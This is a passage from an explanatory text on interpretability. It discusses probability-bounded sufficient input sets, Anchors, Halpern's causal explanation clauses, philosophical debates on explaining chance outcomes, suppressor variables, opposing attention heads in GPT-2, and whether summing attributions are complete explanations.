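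The order in which a program tries to remove inputs can also affect how many it keeps. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, describe a small classifier with three inputs and a bound of 0.7. The third input alone meets the bound. But a program that starts with the third input can remove it, because the other two give a probability of 0.75, and must then keep both.

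In their 2021 paper, Izza and colleagues also propose a bound that avoids these difficulties. It limits the probability that a random input both matches the fixed values and gets a different output. Fixing more values can never raise this probability. For the example network, it is 1/8 with *a* fixed, still 1/8 with *a* and *c* fixed, and 0 with *a* and *b* fixed.

However, this probability is also small whenever few random inputs match the fixed values. If ten binary inputs are fixed, it is below 1 in 1,000, even if almost every matching input gets a different output. A program can find sets that meet this bound more easily, but the bound gives little information about how reliably fixing the named inputs keeps the output the same.

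### How hard the smallest set is to find

Finding the smallest δ-relevant set is difficult because each additional input doubles the number of possible sets, as with Shapley values, and checking even one set exactly can require counting outputs across every combination of values for the inputs that set leaves free.

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, for any δ from 1/2 up to but not including 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of a given size exists is NP^PP-complete. NP contains problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution, and PP contains problems about whether a majority of cases have some property. An NP^PP-complete problem is as hard as any problem that can be solved by guessing an answer and quickly checking it using a machine that answers PP questions instantly. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) notes that researchers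 assume NP^PP is significantly harder than NP or PP.

A program can estimate the probability by running the network on random inputs and checking how often the output stays the same. This gives a wrong answer only when the true probability is very close to δ, and Wäldchen and colleagues show that the counting problem becomes much easier if the program doesn't have to decide those cases correctly.

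Finding a small set remains hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no reasonably fast program can always find a set at most d^(1−α) times as large as the smallest one, where d is the number of inputs and α is any positive number. For 10,000 pixels and α = 0.1, that factor is about 4,000. Even that guarantee would be nearly worthless, because selecting every pixel already gives a set at most 10,000 times as large as the smallest.

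These results describe the worst case over all functions that can be built from AND, OR and NOT. A neural network can represent any of these functions, but a trained network may be much easier to explain. People also rarely need the smallest set. The results are mainly a reason to doubt any claim that a program can find the smallest set for every network.

### What programs have computed

Izza and his co-authors found sets for several kinds of model. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input, and a decision diagram is similar, but its branches can rejoin. A random forest combines the votes of many trees. In a binarized neural network, the weights and the values passed between layers are all −1 or 1. Each range in the table covers the averages for different datasets.

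| Model | Bound | Inputs in a sufficient set | Inputs in a set that meets the bound | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 0.95 | 4.4 to 8.2 | 3.8 to 8.0 | up to 0.01 |
| Decision diagrams | 0.95 | 3.0 to 7.9 | 3.0 to 7.8 | up to 1.5 |
| Random forests | 0.95 | 2.2 to 21.5 | 1.7 to 8.9 | 0.13 to 6.6 |
| Binarized neural networks | 0.99 | 18.6 to 29.7 | 9.0 to 12.6 | 28 to 345 |

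All of these sets come from removing inputs one at a time. Izza and colleagues also computed the smallest sets for the decision trees. This took up to 18 seconds on average, and the resulting sets were hardly any smaller. At least 96% of the sets from the one-pass program contained no smaller set that met the bound. So the irregular probabilities, which cause much trouble in theory, did little harm for these models.

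How much a bound shortens the explanation depends on the model. For a random forest trained on radar data with 34 inputs, the average explanation fell from 21.5 inputs to 2.9. For a forest trained on a parity problem, where the correct output depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even, it only fell from 6.8 to 6.4. If a model has learned parity perfectly, leaving one relevant input free makes both outputs equally likely, so an explanation must fix them all to raise the probability above 1/2.

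The binarized networks distinguished between two handwritten digits, such as 0 and 8, in images whose pixels were black or white. Fixing about ten pixels was enough to keep the output the same in 99% of cases. The other pixels were black or white at random, so the 99% figure applies mostly to images that looked like static rather than digits. To calculate the probabilities, Izza and colleagues translated each network into a logical formula and used a program that estimates how many solutions a formula has. The program timed out on 11 of 100 images for the network that distinguished 0 from 8.

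For the random forests, they estimated the probabilities by sampling, which doesn't require a formula. To be within ε of the true probability, except with a chance of at most η, the number of random inputs has to be at least

ln(2/η) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and η = 0.05, this is 18,445 runs, however large the model is. Anyone who can run a large language model could therefore check one proposed set of words. But searching for a set by trying to remove each token of a 1,000-token prompt would take more than 18 million runs at this accuracy, and still more to keep the chance of any error across all the tests at 5%.

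Sampling also weakens the guarantee. It can show only that the output very likely stays the same with a probability of at least 0.95, give or take a small error. A report that gives only the 0.95 leaves out the size of that error and how likely the bound is to hold.

### Anchors

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published Anchors, a method of this kind, in 2018. It explains an output with a rule that the input satisfies, such as "*a* is 1". The rule's precision is the probability that an input satisfying it gets the same output. Its coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy it. For the example network, "*a* is 1" has a precision of 3/4 and a coverage of 1/2, while "*a* is 1 and *b* is 1" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/4. Anchors estimates precision by running the model on random variations of the input, and looks for a rule with high coverage among those that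 seem precise enough.

Ribeiro and his co-authors compared anchors with linear explanations, such as those from their earlier method LIME, which fits a weighted sum to the model's behaviour around one input. In their user study, people who saw anchors predicted the model's outputs on new inputs more accurately, and with less effort, than people who saw linear explanations or none. This is plausible because an anchor is a rule that specifies which inputs it applies to, whereas the weights in a linear explanation don't show how far from the original input they hold. However, the study tested whether people could predict the outputs, which is narrower than testing whether they understood them.

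Izza, Huang and colleagues tested whether anchors are as precise as they are meant to be. For decision trees, they could calculate a rule's precision exactly, assuming that all inputs are equally likely. They ran Anchors with its default precision target of 0.95, sampling from the same uniform distribution. The average precision reached the target on only one of seven datasets and was between 0.32 and 0.94 on the others. On one dataset, more than 80% of the input features in the average rule were ones the tree hadn't used for that output.

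When Anchors drew its samples from the training data rather than uniformly, its average precision was between 0.32 and 0.77. This comparison is less fair, because the researchers still calculated precision over all possible inputs. They were also promoting a rival method. Even so, the results with uniform samples are a good reason not to treat an estimated precision as a guarantee.

The same paper's broader objection to methods like Anchors goes too far. The objection is that an explanation offers no insight into why a bank declined a loan if the facts it gives are consistent with both an approved loan and a declined one. This would also rule out the δ-relevant sets that the paper recommends. For example, "*a* was 1" is consistent with an output of 0, which the network gives on (1,0,1). It still provides some insight, because output 1 has probability 3/4 when *a* is 1 and only 1/4 when *a*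 is 0. A δ-relevant set adds knowledge of how common the exceptions are, if a program computes the set exactly.

### Halpern's necessity and sufficiency clauses

A high probability doesn't show that the named inputs had anything to do with the output. In 2016, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern proposed a definition that requires both a high probability and a connection between the inputs and the output. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) applies this definition to networks that label pictures.

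The definition starts with a set of contexts, the situations that someone considers possible. For a network, a context can simply be an input. A group of facts is an actual cause of the output if changing those facts would have changed the output, perhaps while holding some other facts as they were, and changing only some of them would not. An explanation then has to satisfy three clauses:

- **Sufficiency.** Setting the cited factors to their stated values produces the output in every context considered.
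- **Necessity.** In every context considered where the cited facts and the output both occur, at least one of the cited facts is part of an actual cause of the output.
- **Minimality.** No smaller part of the explanation satisfies the other two clauses.

For the example network on (1,1,1), with all eight inputs as contexts, the explanation is that *a* and *b* were 1. On (1,1,0), changing *a* and *b* together would change the output, though changing *a* alone would not. So *a* is still part of an actual cause there, and the necessity clause holds.

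Chockler and Halpern defend this way of stating the clause with the example of an election that a candidate wins if any of three people votes for her. If all three do, the actual cause is the three votes together, because all of them would have to change for her to lose. A stricter version of the clause, which researchers used in 2021, requires the explanation to contain a whole actual cause, so it accepts only "all three voted for her". Halpern's version accepts any one of the three votes as an explanation, which seems right because one vote was enough for her to win.

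An explanation rarely satisfies the clauses in every context, so Halpern also defines partial explanations, with goodness (α, β). The number α is a lower bound on how often the necessity clause holds in contexts where the cited facts and the output both occur. The number β is a lower bound on the probability that setting the factors to the stated values produces the output. In the example network, "*a* was 1" is a partial explanation with goodness (1, 3/4). "*c* was 1" has goodness (0, 1/4) at best, because *c* = 1 is never part of what causes an output of 1.

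If the inputs are independent, β is the same probability as in the definition of a δ-relevant set, but it can differ if they are correlated. Suppose again that the network has a fourth input *d*, which it ignores, and that *d* always equals *a* in the input distribution. Inputs drawn from this distribution with *d* = 1 give an output of 1 with probability 3/4, so *d* alone meets a bound of 0.75. But β is the probability of that output after someone sets *d* to 1 without changing the other inputs, which is 1/2. The necessity clause also excludes *d*, because changing *d* never changes the output.

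Chockler and Halpern give an example where the sufficiency clause alone would accept a pixel that hardly ever matters. A classifier takes a row of black and white pixels and normally outputs 0 if the number of black pixels after the first one is even, which has a probability of 0.9. The first pixel matters only when all the others are white, in which case the output is 0 if the first pixel is black and 1 if it is white. Fixing the first pixel as black therefore gives the output 0 a probability of 0.9, and fixing nothing gives it slightly less. With a bound of 0.9, the first pixel counts as a minimal explanation. But if there are ten other pixels, it is part of a cause in only 1 of every 512 cases where it is black and the output is 0, so α is tiny. They admit that the example is contrived, but it shows that under a fixed bound, a pixel that barely changes the probability can be the whole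 explanation.

David Watson and colleagues, in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021), use a simpler pair of measures. A condition's probability of sufficiency is the share of inputs meeting the condition that get the output, and its probability of necessity is the share of inputs getting the output that meet the condition. For the example network, these are the results for an output of 1:

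| Condition | Probability of sufficiency | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| *b* = 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| *c* = 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The longer condition guarantees the output, but half of the inputs that give a 1 don't meet it, so the network often reaches the same output in another way. This does not mean that *a* and *b* were unnecessary on (1,1,1), where changing either one would have changed the output. Halpern's α is better suited to judging whether they were necessary, because it depends on what caused the output in each context.

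### Absent features and rare events

Humphreys's lists could not include a factor whose absence allowed the output to occur. Halpern's definition includes such factors because it treats 0 like any other value. The example network's output on (1,0,0) was 1 because *a* was 1 and *c* was 0.

An absence in a picture is harder to explain. Suppose a classifier labels a brain scan "no tumor". Chockler and Halpern note that programs for explaining image classifiers usually rank the pixels by importance and build an explanation from the highest-ranked ones. But a tumor can appear anywhere in the brain, so every pixel is about equally important and there is no obvious ranking to start from.

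Tumours are also rare, so if the scans come from the general population, far more than 99% of them will show no tumour, and almost any pixel will seem to guarantee the no-tumour label. A single dark pixel can even do well on the necessity clause, because if it is bright in some picture of a tumour, changing it and certain other pixels to match that picture will usually change the label to "tumor". But nobody would accept one dark pixel as the reason for thinking that a patient is healthy.

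Chockler and Halpern keep the definition but change the contexts. They suggest using scans of patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, and requiring α and β to be very close to 1. The explanation would then have to include pixels from every likely tumour site. Another option is to consider only contexts in which the regions that don't look suspicious are blank, so that the explanation focuses on the places a radiologist would discuss. Someone who knows how small a tumour can be could also choose a net of healthy pixels spaced too closely for a tumour to fit between them.

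These proposals are sensible, but the paper doesn't test them on a classifier. They also make the explanation depend heavily on a decision made beforehand, such as which group of patients to consider. The same pixel on the same scan can be an excellent explanation for one group and a poor one for another, even though the network is the same.

### Reasons and alternatives that a bound leaves out

"With *a* and *b* fixed, the output is certain to be 1" leaves out the reason, which is that *a* and *b* add 3 to the score while *c* can take away only 2. Anyone can get this from the formula in the example, but finding out why a set is sufficient in a large network takes a different kind of work. Some of the words in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" might be enough to make the model write "DAG", but a list of those words would not show, as the attribution graph did, that the model used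 their first letters.

A bound also doesn't show how many other sets would have met it. Chockler and Halpern describe a picture of a cat for which the ears and nose might be enough, or the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur. Most programs return only one of these sets. Someone who sees "ears and nose" could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the network would not have recognized a cat with its head hidden.

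The number of alternatives can be large. In their 2023 paper, Izza and colleagues counted how many inputs appear in at least one minimal sufficient set. For the random forest trained on radar data, the average was 33 of the 34 inputs. A typical probability-bounded explanation therefore contained only about three of the many inputs that could have appeared in some explanation, and which ones it contained depended partly on the order in which the program tried to remove them.

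One remedy is to report, for each input, the share of minimal sufficient sets that contain it. For the cat, if those three sets are the only ones, each of the six features would get 1/3. On (1,1,1), *a* and *b* would each get 1 and *c* would get 0. But this gives every input a number again, so the explanation loses the brevity that a partial one was supposed to have. It may be better to state one set and its bound, and say whether other sets exist.

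## Improbable outputs, opposite outputs and conditions that worked against the output

Without sampling, the inputs *a* and *b* together guarantee an output of 1 on (1,1,1), so an explanation of that output can leave out *c*. If the system samples, however, it outputs 0 on the same input in about 38% of runs, and *c* seems to be the main reason for those 0s. The inputs, weights and probabilities are the same in every run, so either the same facts can explain opposite outputs or at least one of the outputs has no explanation.

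### Four claims called symmetry

Philosophers discuss this problem in terms of symmetry, a word that they and machine-learning researchers also use for other things. Here, symmetry would mean that the same facts explain an outcome on one occasion and its opposite on another.

Hempel defended a different symmetry, between explanation and prediction. He held that any adequate explanation could have served as a prediction if someone had known the facts beforehand, and that any adequate prediction could serve as an explanation afterwards. Untreated syphilis is a standard counterexample to the first claim. It leads to paresis, a brain disease, in only about a quarter of patients, so a doctor can't predict paresis from it. But nobody gets paresis without it, and most people accept that it explains a patient's paresis.

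Two facts can sometimes each be inferred from the other when only one explains the other. Someone who knows the sun's position can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the flagpole's height, or the height from the length of the shadow. The height explains the length of the shadow, but not the other way round. Woodward makes the same point with paresis, which shows with certainty that the patient has syphilis but doesn't explain the syphilis. The paresis example is also a counterexample to the second half of Hempel's thesis.

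The symmetry axiom for attribution methods requires interchangeable inputs to receive equal shares. It has no bearing on whether the same facts can explain both an output of 1 and an output of 0.

### Principle 1

Most theories of explanation had shared an assumption that Salmon calls Principle 1: if circumstances of one type explain an outcome on one occasion, circumstances of the same type can't explain an incompatible outcome on another. Deductive explanations satisfy the principle because consistent premises never entail both an outcome and its opposite. Hempel's statistical explanations satisfy it because two incompatible outcomes can't both be highly probable.

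Salmon rejects Principle 1 because he accepts another principle, that we understand the improbable results of a chance process as well as the probable ones. If the sigmoid formula and the input explain a sampled 1, they explain a sampled 0 equally well. Anyone who agrees with this must give up either Principle 1 or explanations of single chance events. The philosophers Wolfgang Stegmüller and Georg Henrik von Wright gave up the explanations, but Salmon kept them, partly because courts need to know why a particular oil tank collapsed or why a particular smoker got lung cancer, and chance may have played a part in both.

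The usual worry about dropping Principle 1 is that doing so allows explanations that fit any outcome. A family might say that a patient recovered because God willed it, and would have said the same if the patient had died. Salmon replies that this explanation fails because nobody can find out independently what God wills. A statistical theory gives each outcome a definite probability, which can be tested. For the example network, anyone can run the input (1,1,1) 10,000 times and check whether close to 62% of the outputs are ones.

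This answers the charge of emptiness well, but it doesn't show that the probabilities explain why the output was 1 rather than 0. On van Fraassen's account, an explanation has to favour the outcome that occurred over its alternatives. The same list of facts can't favour 1 in one run and 0 in the next.

### Whether large probabilities explain better

Egalitarians agree with Salmon that the size of the probability doesn't matter. Elitists hold that only probable outcomes have explanations, or that probable outcomes have better explanations than improbable ones.

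The egalitarian case rests mainly on processes that really are chancy. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, held that an explanation of an improbable decay should describe the mechanism that made the decay possible. He thought that anyone who asks for more is asking for a reason why the decay happened rather than not, and that no such reason exists.

In *Probable Explanation*, Mellor (1976) defends the requirement of high probability but accepts most of the criticisms of Hempel. His example is getting at least one tail in ten tosses of a fair coin, which has a probability of 1,023 in 1,024. That probability results from how the coin is made. Mellor insists that the probability has to be objective, because what people expect doesn't affect how a coin lands.

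Elitists also appeal to how scientists work. Strevens (2000), in *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?*, argues that past and present explanations in statistical physics show that larger probabilities do explain better. Large collections of atoms make this plausible. Hempel, for example, discussed 10 milligrams of radon, of which about 2.5 milligrams should remain after two half-lives. Salmon reports that the chance of the amount differing from this by more than 0.1 milligrams is almost unimaginably small. John Watkins concluded that physics explains how much radon is left but not why any one atom decayed.

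In *A Defense of Low-Probability Scientific Explanations*, Clatterbuck (2020) replies that biology is a better test. She argues that biologists preferred theories that gave outcomes their correct probabilities, whether high or low.

Woodward describes how each side can argue from evidence. Suppose that under some theory a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. An elitist can argue that a single head supports the theory and a single tail counts against it, which would be odd if the theory explained both equally well. An egalitarian can point out that exactly 700 heads in 1,000 tosses is excellent evidence for the theory, even though the probability of that exact number under the theory is only 0.0275.

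Both arguments assume that evidence supports a theory because the theory explains it, and Woodward rejects this. Statisticians test hypotheses without asking what they explain. The 700 heads support the figure of 0.7 because that result would be much less probable under other figures. If the coin were fair, exactly 700 heads would be more than 10³⁵ times less probable.

He also thinks that elitism leads to strange judgments of theories. If quantum mechanics correctly gives a particle a 0.5 chance of crossing one barrier and a 0.8 chance of crossing another, an elitist must say that it explains the first crossing less well, even though it is equally exact about what the chance depends on in both cases. Egalitarianism avoids this result, but Woodward calls it an idle wheel because it never changes anyone's assessment of a theory whose probabilities are correct.

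Elitism is partly right about single outputs. A developer can make a language model sample less randomly, so that the probability of its preferred token rises from 0.6 to 0.99. The output then depends more on the prompt and less on the random draw, so it seems fair to say that the prompt explains more of what the model wrote. But this difference comes from changing the system. If the true probability is 0.6, citing a different number can't improve the explanation.

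### Jones and Smith

Woodward tests both views on two patients with untreated syphilis, each with a 0.25 probability of developing paresis. Jones develops it and Smith doesn't.

| View | Does syphilis explain Jones's paresis? | Does syphilis explain why Smith has no paresis? |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Yes | Yes, equally well |
| Elitist, if 0.75 is high enough | No | Yes |
| Woodward | Yes | No |

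Nearly everyone would agree with the last row. For Woodward, it also doesn't depend on the probabilities, because Jones couldn't have developed paresis without syphilis. He concludes that Principle 1 is true, so an outcome can't depend on a condition if the opposite outcome would have depended on it in the same way.

The example is strong evidence against the other two views, but Humphreys could accept the last row too. Syphilis raises the chance of paresis, so it lowers the chance of avoiding paresis, and Smith stayed free of paresis *despite* having syphilis. A factor that raises the chance of one outcome always lowers the chance of its opposite, so it can't contribute to both.

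This also clears up much of the puzzle about the sampled outputs. When the network draws a 1 on (1,1,1), the explanation is that *a* and *b* were 1, despite *c* being 1. When it draws a 0, the explanation is that *c* was 1, despite *a* and *b* being 1. Both explanations mention the same three facts, but each fact that raises the chance of one output lowers the chance of the other. Salmon's list of probabilities looks the same for both outputs because it doesn't separate the facts that raised the output's chance from those that lowered it. So if raising an output's chance is enough to explain it, Principle 1 is true of each input but false of the whole list.

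Papineau denies that raising an outcome's probability is enough to explain it. Suppose that 90% of infected people who take penicillin recover, but only 10% of those over 70 do. A patient over 70 takes it and recovers. On a view like Humphreys's, she recovered because of the penicillin, despite her age, if penicillin helps old people at all. Papineau objects that her recovery was improbable even with everything in her favour, so nothing explains why she recovered. He thinks a raised probability is good evidence that some cause is at work, but when the outcome is a matter of chance, causes explain only its probability.

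Papineau is right that the explanation doesn't show why she was among the lucky 10%. But doctors would still want to know whether penicillin had improved her chances, and they can learn this from "because of the penicillin, despite her age". The phrase is misleading only if someone takes it to mean that she would have died without the drug.

### An improbable token

At the recorded step, the language model assigned probabilities of 49.75% to "know", 43.91% to "have" and 3.18% to "need". Suppose it samples "need".

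For an egalitarian, the prompt, the weights and the 3.18% explain "need" as well as they would have explained "know". An elitist says that "need" has no explanation, or a poor one. But a strict elitist can't explain "know" either, because its probability was slightly below 50%. They can explain why the token was either "know" or "have" (a probability of almost 94%) and why "know" appeared at least once in ten draws (99.9%). So for a strict elitist, whether an output has an explanation depends heavily on how someone describes it.

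The problem gets worse as outputs get longer. If a model writes 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it, the whole passage had a probability of about 1 in 38,000. An elitist would have to say that each token has an explanation but the passage doesn't.

On Woodward's view, the prompt and the weights explain why "need" had a 3.18% chance, and the chance explains nothing further. A phrase in the prompt can still explain the token if the model wouldn't have written "need" without it. If the phrase raised the chance from practically zero, the model almost certainly wouldn't have. If it raised the chance from 2%, the model might have written "need" anyway. Someone who has the seed can check by removing the phrase and running the model again with the same random numbers. Of the three answers, this kind of explanation is the most useful for anyone investigating a rare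 harmful output, because it identifies something a developer could change.

Even a condition that raised the chance of an output may have played no part in producing it. In *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?*, Hitchcock describes two gunmen who shoot at a vase, each with a 50% chance of hitting it. The second shot raises the chance that the vase shatters from 50% to 75%, but only the first shot hits, so the second plays no part in breaking the vase.

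In another of Hitchcock's cases, two people push a light source, and each push turns it by 30 degrees. Together, the pushes give a photon a 75% chance of passing through a filter, and it passes. It makes no sense to ask whose push got the photon through, because both pushes contributed to a single chance. The example network's inputs work the same way, because the formula adds them into one score before the system draws an output. A system that blocks a message if either of two models classifies it as spam is more like the case of the gunmen. If only one model classifies the message as spam, that model is the reason for the block, however much the other had added to the chance of one.

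### Two influences that cancel

When *b* is hidden, Salmon's list doesn't distinguish inputs where *a* and *c* are both 1 from inputs where both are 0, because the probability of output 1 stays at 1/2 in both cases.

Shapley values can show that a condition worked against the output. To divide the change in probability between *a* and *c* alone, we average over two orders. If we learn *a* = 1 first, the probability rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and learning *c* = 1 then returns it to 1/2. If we learn *c* = 1 first, the probability falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and learning *a* = 1 then returns it to 1/2.

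| What the observer learns | Share of *a* | Share of *c* | Total change | Probability of output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1 and *c* = 1 | +1/4 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| *a* = 0 and *c* = 0 | −1/4 | +1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

A list of probabilities could contain the same information if it kept the intermediate steps. For example, "1/2 with neither known, 3/4 with *a*, 1/4 with *c*, 1/2 with both" shows the conflict. A report that gives only the final number loses this information. Attributions can lose it too, because a program that gives one figure for the combined effect of *a* and *c* on the score would add 2 and −2 and report 0.

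Once all three inputs are known, the forms of explanation treat *c* = 1 on (1,1,1) very differently.

| Form of explanation | What it reports about *c* |
|---|---|
| Salmon's list | Nothing separate: the input is in the cell where output 1 has probability 1 |
| Humphreys's sentence, for the score | The score was high enough for a 1 despite *c* |
| Shapley values for the decision, average baseline | −1/6 |
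| Integrated gradients for the score, baseline (0,0,0) | −2 |
| Minimal sufficient set | Nothing: the set is *a* and *b* |

The sufficient set leaves out *c* because *c* can't change the decision while *a* and *b* are both 1. But suppose *c* = 1 stands for a missed payment and output 1 for a loan approval. A customer who is told only about *a* and *b* doesn't learn that the missed payment worked against her. If *b* drops to 0 before her next application, she will be refused, though she would still be approved without the missed payment. A minimal sufficient set for that refusal, on (1,0,1), consists of *b* = 0 and *c* = 1.

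She would have found a warning in Humphreys's sentence, and the attribution of −2 would also have shown her how much the missed payment counted. The shorter answer is better for someone who only needs to know what secured this decision, but it should not imply that everything it omits was harmless.

### Compared with what?

Whether a condition counts as contributing or counteracting depends on what it is compared with. Hitchcock (1993), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*, discusses an example of Humphreys's in which patients recover with probability 0.2 on a placebo, 0.4 on a moderate dose of a drug and 0.9 on a strong dose. The moderate dose raises a patient's chance of recovery compared with the placebo but lowers it compared with the strong dose.

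| Alternative to the moderate dose | Chance of recovery with the alternative | Effect of the moderate dose |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.2 | Raises the chance |
| Strong dose | 0.9 | Lowers the chance |
| Placebo or strong dose, equally often | 0.55 | Lowers the chance |
| Placebo three times as often as strong dose | 0.375 | Raises the chance |

The last two rows compare a moderate dose with "not a moderate dose", so the answer depends on how often doctors prescribe the alternatives, even though that frequency doesn't affect what the drug does in a patient's body.

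Humphreys avoids the problem by comparing with a neutral state, here the placebo. Hitchcock objects that some factors, such as blood pressure, have no suitable neutral state. If zero blood pressure is neutral, dangerously high blood pressure counts as helping people survive, and if healthy blood pressure is neutral, having it counts as making no difference. He concludes that causes don't divide objectively into positive and negative. A full description gives the chance of the outcome for every value of the factor, and words like "because" and "despite" describe parts of that relationship.

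Hitchcock's other paper describes a golfer who slices her shot badly. The ball bounces off a tree and into the hole. It went in because of the slice if the alternative was not swinging at all, but despite the slice if the alternative was hitting the ball straight.

The baseline of an attribution method plays the same role as the alternative in these examples. If *c* in the example network could also be 2, the attribution to *c* = 1 for the score would be −2 with a baseline of 0 and +2 with a baseline of 2. If 0, 1 and 2 were equally common, the attribution would be 0 with their average as the baseline. That zero could be misread as meaning that *c* had no effect, although changing *c* to 0 or 2 would have changed the score by 2. A report that lists *c* as a counteracting condition therefore needs to add "compared with 0".

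The sign of a condition's effect can also depend on other conditions, as it did for the word "not" in film reviews. Salmon's example is sand on a road, which makes a car more likely to skid if the road is dry and less likely if it is icy. Naming the alternative, a road without sand, doesn't determine the sign.

### Inputs that remove noise

An input can have a negative attribution even if it has no association with what the network is trained to predict. Suppose a network estimates an object's brightness from two pixels. Pixel 1 records the object's brightness plus the room's lighting, and pixel 2 records only the lighting. The network subtracts pixel 2 from pixel 1. Statisticians call pixel 2 a suppressor variable because it improves the prediction by removing noise from another variable.

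Suppose the object is 5 units brighter than average and the lighting is 3 units brighter than average. Measured from their averages, pixel 1 is then 8, pixel 2 is 3 and the output is 5. With the average as the baseline, integrated gradients gives 8 to pixel 1 and −3 to pixel 2. Better lighting would have raised both pixels equally and left the output at 5, so the −3 doesn't mean that the object looked bright despite the lighting. Pixel 2 works against the output only if someone changes it and leaves pixel 1 alone.

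Shapley values with conditional expectations give yet another answer. Assume that brightness and lighting are independent and have the same distribution. Given only that pixel 1 is 8, the best prediction is 4, because half of the pixel's value is expected to come from the object. Learning pixel 2 raises the prediction to 5. Learning pixel 2 first doesn't change the prediction, so averaging over the two orders in which the pixels can be learned gives +4.5 for pixel 1 and +0.5 for pixel 2. Pixel 2 therefore contributes to the output according to this method, although it counteracts the output according to another.

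In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues drew attention to this problem in brain research. Their paper, *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging*, shows that a linear model can give a large weight to a sensor that records none of the brain signal of interest. They recommend converting the weights into a pattern that shows how strongly each sensor varies with the signal. For the two pixels, the weights are 1 and −1, and the pattern is 1 and 0.

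In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues worked out mathematically how a range of explanation methods behave on a two-input classification problem. Only one input differed between the two classes, but the noise in the two inputs was correlated. Most of the methods gave some importance to the input that did not differ between the classes.

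An explanation of the network's output should include pixel 2, because the network uses it. But it would be wrong to conclude that pixel 2 shows something about the object. On a medical scan, a doctor could easily mistake a highlighted region for a sign of disease when the network was using it to correct for the scanner's settings. The pattern that Haufe and colleagues recommend guards against this mistake, but it would leave out a pixel that the network needs.

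### Components that oppose or replace one another

Conditions inside a network can also work against its output. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary". Some attention heads raise the score of "Mary" by copying the name from earlier in the sentence. Other heads, which the researchers call negative name movers, lower it.

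When the researchers disabled the main heads that copy the name, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only about 5%. Other heads, which had done little before, took over the copying. Someone who only removed the main heads and measured the change could therefore have concluded that they hardly mattered.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains how one of the opposing heads works. If earlier layers favour a word that appears in the prompt, the head lowers that word's score. The researchers attribute 76.9% of the head's effect to this mechanism. It also accounts for part of the compensation, because the head suppresses "Mary" less when the copying heads stop promoting it.

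A made-up example shows how much two measurements can differ. Suppose a copying head adds 3 to a word's score, an opposing head subtracts half of what the copying head adds, and a backup head adds 1 only when the copying head is off.

| | Copying head | Opposing head | Backup head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | +3 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Copying head removed, others respond | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
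| Copying head removed, others held at their normal values | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

Removing the copying head lowers the score by 0.5 if the other heads can respond and by 3 if they can't. Woodward discusses a similar case, in which one disease sometimes causes a second disease directly and sometimes gives immunity to it. He recommends holding the immunity fixed to see what the first disease does by itself. Holding the other heads at their normal values does the same for the network and gives the drop of 3. That figure is better for explaining how the model produced this answer, while 0.5 is better for predicting what would happen if a developer removed the head.

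## Whether an attribution that sums to the output is a complete explanation

Papers on attribution methods often call the summation property "completeness", which suggests that the attribution leaves nothing out. For the example network's score, that is nearly true. On the input (1,1,1) with a baseline of (0,0,0), integrated gradients assigns 2 to *a*, 1 to *b* and −2 to *c*. Because the score is a weighted sum, these three numbers and the baseline score of −0.5 are enough to calculate the score on all eight inputs.

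But other attributions for the same input add up just as exactly.

| What is divided | Method | Baseline | *a* | *b* | *c* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Integrated gradients | (0,0,0) | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Score | Integrated gradients | (1,1,0) | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Score | Integrated gradients | (0,1,1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Decision | Shapley values | (0,0,0) | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1 |
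| Decision | Shapley values | (1,1,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the baseline (0,0,0), *a* and *b* get equal shares of the decision but unequal shares of the score. *c* counts as much as *a* towards the score but only half as much towards the decision. If we change the baseline to (1,1,0), the score falls from 2.5 on the baseline to 0.5 on the input, and *c* gets the whole change of −2. The decision is 1 on both, so it has no change to attribute.

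Each of these rows is correct, but for a different question, such as why the score was 0.5 rather than −0.5, or why it was 0.5 rather than 2.5. If *c* = 1 stands for a missed payment, a customer might well want to compare herself with someone who differs only in having paid. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) recommends a similar comparison for loans. A baseline that shares the applicant's age gives no credit to age, so the explanation covers only things she could change. But a customer who sees only "0, 0, −2" could conclude that *a* and *b* played no part, although the score would have been negative without either of them.

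An attribution can be complete only with respect to a chosen quantity and baseline. Once those are fixed, an attribution that sums to the output is a complete explanation of the example network's score because the formula is linear, but most networks are not linear.

### What a correct sum can leave out

Suppose two networks each have two inputs with values of 0 or 1. One outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and the other outputs 1 if at least one of them is. On the input (1,1) with a baseline of (0,0), both outputs rise from 0 to 1, and each input has a Shapley value of 1/2 in both networks. Integrated gradients also gives each input 1/2 if the networks compute *xy* and *x* + *y* − *xy*.

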